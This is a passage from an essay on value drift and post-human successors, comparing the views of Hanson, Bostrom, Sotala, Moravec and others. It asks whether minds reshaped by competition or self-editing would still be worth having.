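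*AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* leaves AI out of its argument. Human cultures are very flexible and have changed at roughly the pace of the economy, which Hanson expects to rise more than fiftyfold within a century or so. If so, our biological descendants would soon have values we find alien, and might be powerful enough to override us while we are still alive. *AI is Acceleration* adds that descendants have always changed their priorities and eventually won most conflicts with living ancestors. Hanson writes that preventing this would require ancestors to acquire "unprecedented powers over descendants".

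Foragers, farmers and office workers all had the same kind of brain, and Sotala's universals survived every change between them. This is decent evidence that ems with unaltered brains would still be recognisably human, however odd their customs. It is almost no evidence about minds that have sold their senses or bought their language from a supplier, because none of our ancestors did either. Hanson complains that most people who answered him worry far more about AIs than about future humans, and can't explain much about why. A fair explanation seems to be that future humans would share our kind of brain.

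A long history of changing values also doesn't mean that anyone should welcome the next change. A commenter on *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk* observes that earlier humans wouldn't have endorsed the drift of human values either. On this view, Hanson has shown that this drift is also something to worry about.

*Tales from the Drift Wars*, by the game designer Frank Lantz, recounts a conversation in which Katja (apparently the researcher Katja Grace) distinguishes two kinds of value. She likes broccoli and wouldn't mind coming to like some other food instead, but she doesn't want to lose the wish to eat food she likes. Asked for a change that would worry her, she suggests AIs that only want to make a profit. Hanson replies that people already want profit. But people also want other things, and those disappear in "all work and no fun".

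Hanson has also become alarmed about what he sees as drift in modern culture. He thinks rich and peaceful societies no longer face enough competition to weed out customs that harm them, such as those that lead to very low birth rates. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes him as saying that he feels "betrayed and adrift" and can no longer stay loyal to his culture. According to a summary by the podcast The Trajectory, he expects the present world order to collapse and a more adaptive one to replace it unless people change course radically.

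His proposed remedies would make selection stronger or imitate it. In *The End of Culture*, he wants people to learn to steer culture deliberately, through more competent governments and values that favour adaptation. He suggests that, instead of valuing adaptation directly, people might aim to have a million people living in space sooner. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* suggests that although most people won't let capitalism run their family lives, they might let it run the lives of AIs or ems, and that this could create enough competition to end the drift. A reader asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to do without people.

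Bostrom worries that selection will be strong enough to remove everything worthwhile from a thriving population, while Hanson worries that it has become too weak to keep a worthwhile population alive. Hanson can mourn his own culture and welcome strange descendants without contradicting himself, because he mainly asks that descendants inherit something from us and last. He also cares whether creatures find their lives worth living.

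### Bostrom and Moravec on what would be worth having

Bostrom judges these populations almost entirely by their worth. He does not mind what a mind is made of, and he leaves open whether we would favour a world of alien minds, since that depends on what they are like. He thinks consciousness is necessary for that worth but not enough, so he also counts "all work and no fun" as a dystopia.

He also describes survivors who would fall between the categories. In a struggle over resources, some people who enjoy art and friendship might stay competitive only by keeping those interests "perpetually suppressed". Such a person has a human mind and a clear line of descent, and what happens to her matters, but her life contains very little that she would choose. Worth therefore covers two questions, whether a being's life matters and whether it goes well. Because the lives of miserable workers would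 matter, a population of them could be worse than no population at all.

Others would accept a wider range of successors. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, calls the preference for human values over AI values largely arbitrary. He expects even AIs that don't share our preferences to be conscious and to have learned our moral concepts, and he would give them some control of the future, much as people do with children who disagree with them. MIT Technology Review's *Our Robotic Children* (2015) reports Schwitzgebel's argument that we would owe conscious machines something closer to what parents owe their children than to what strangers owe each other. That is a strong reason to treat such beings well once they exist, but not a reason to make them in place of somebody else. Parents who love their children can also still care which values they teach them.

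Moravec most clearly separates a mind's worth from its resemblance to us, because he admires the mind that he refuses to call human. His 1988 book *Mind Children* had already described intelligent machines as offspring who would outgrow us, and he was content for humanity to fade away like an elderly parent. In his view, the successors in cyberspace would have concerns as far beyond ours as ours are beyond those of bacteria.

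He did imagine a kind of afterlife for us. One of these enormous minds might occasionally recall a human event in such detail that the person it remembered would be alive inside the memory. He thought our entire history would be replayed many times, sometimes accurately and sometimes with artistic improvements, and that the present moment is almost certainly one of the replays. If the recalled people were conscious, they would resemble us perfectly and their lives would matter. But they could build nothing that outlasted the memory, and they would exist only if one of these minds happened to take an interest in them.

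### Giving up a trait and losing to those who did

A taste for music could disappear because everyone who has it gives it up, or because the people who keep it leave fewer copies. Many people feel that the difference matters morally. Their best argument is that someone driven out of work by rivals has a complaint, because she lost something she wanted to keep, while a woman who drops music because she would rather work has lost nothing she still wants. Bostrom mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose members have sworn not to have children. Their lines will end, and hardly anyone thinks they are wronging somebody. To stop people from changing themselves, an authority would have to tell adults which minds they may have, perhaps to preserve tastes that nobody would miss. A reader of Sotala's essay asked why we should privilege the present, when our descendants might prefer themselves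 to us.

The opposing argument is that people would make these choices under competitive pressure. Sotala warns that "If you don't do it, then someone else will", and Moravec's humans buy their replacement parts because they are falling behind. To estimate how much room a worker would have to refuse, suppose pay settles 10% above the running cost of the most efficient workers. If an edit makes rivals 5% cheaper to run, a worker who refuses it still earns 4.5% more than she costs. Once edits have cut rivals' costs by more than about 9%, her pay no longer covers her hardware, and she must accept the edits or stop running. Nobody has threatened her, but her consent means much less than it did when she could refuse and still cover her costs.

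Small changes can add up to a bad result even without competition. Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and adjusts her brain to feel slightly better all the time. Permanent bliss then seems less unpleasant to her than it did before, so she adjusts her brain a little more. Each version of her approves of the next, but the first would have been horrified by the last. Bostrom's safety pact lets a trusted copy undo a change, based on the judgement of the person as she was before it. This protects her from gradually becoming someone she never wanted to be. But it also gives her earlier self authority over her later one, and few adults would want their 15-year-old selves to have that power.

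Copying also weakens the contrast. If a woman removes her own taste for music and a lender then makes a million copies of her, the copies never had the choice she had. And selection among unaltered people can make a taste rare without taking it from anybody. A musician who refuses to be copied may be outcompeted as other people's copies fill the world around her, yet live happily on her savings for centuries and have no complaint.

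Knowing whether a trait was lost by choice or through competition helps us judge who has been wronged, but it helps much less in judging whether the resulting world is good. People can each choose reasonably and together lose something they would all have paid to keep, as in Bostrom's example of the fund that nobody contributes to. His subsidy for minds that stay whole would help with both problems, because people could refuse an edit and still pay for their hardware. If they gave up music under those conditions, it would be much harder to object.
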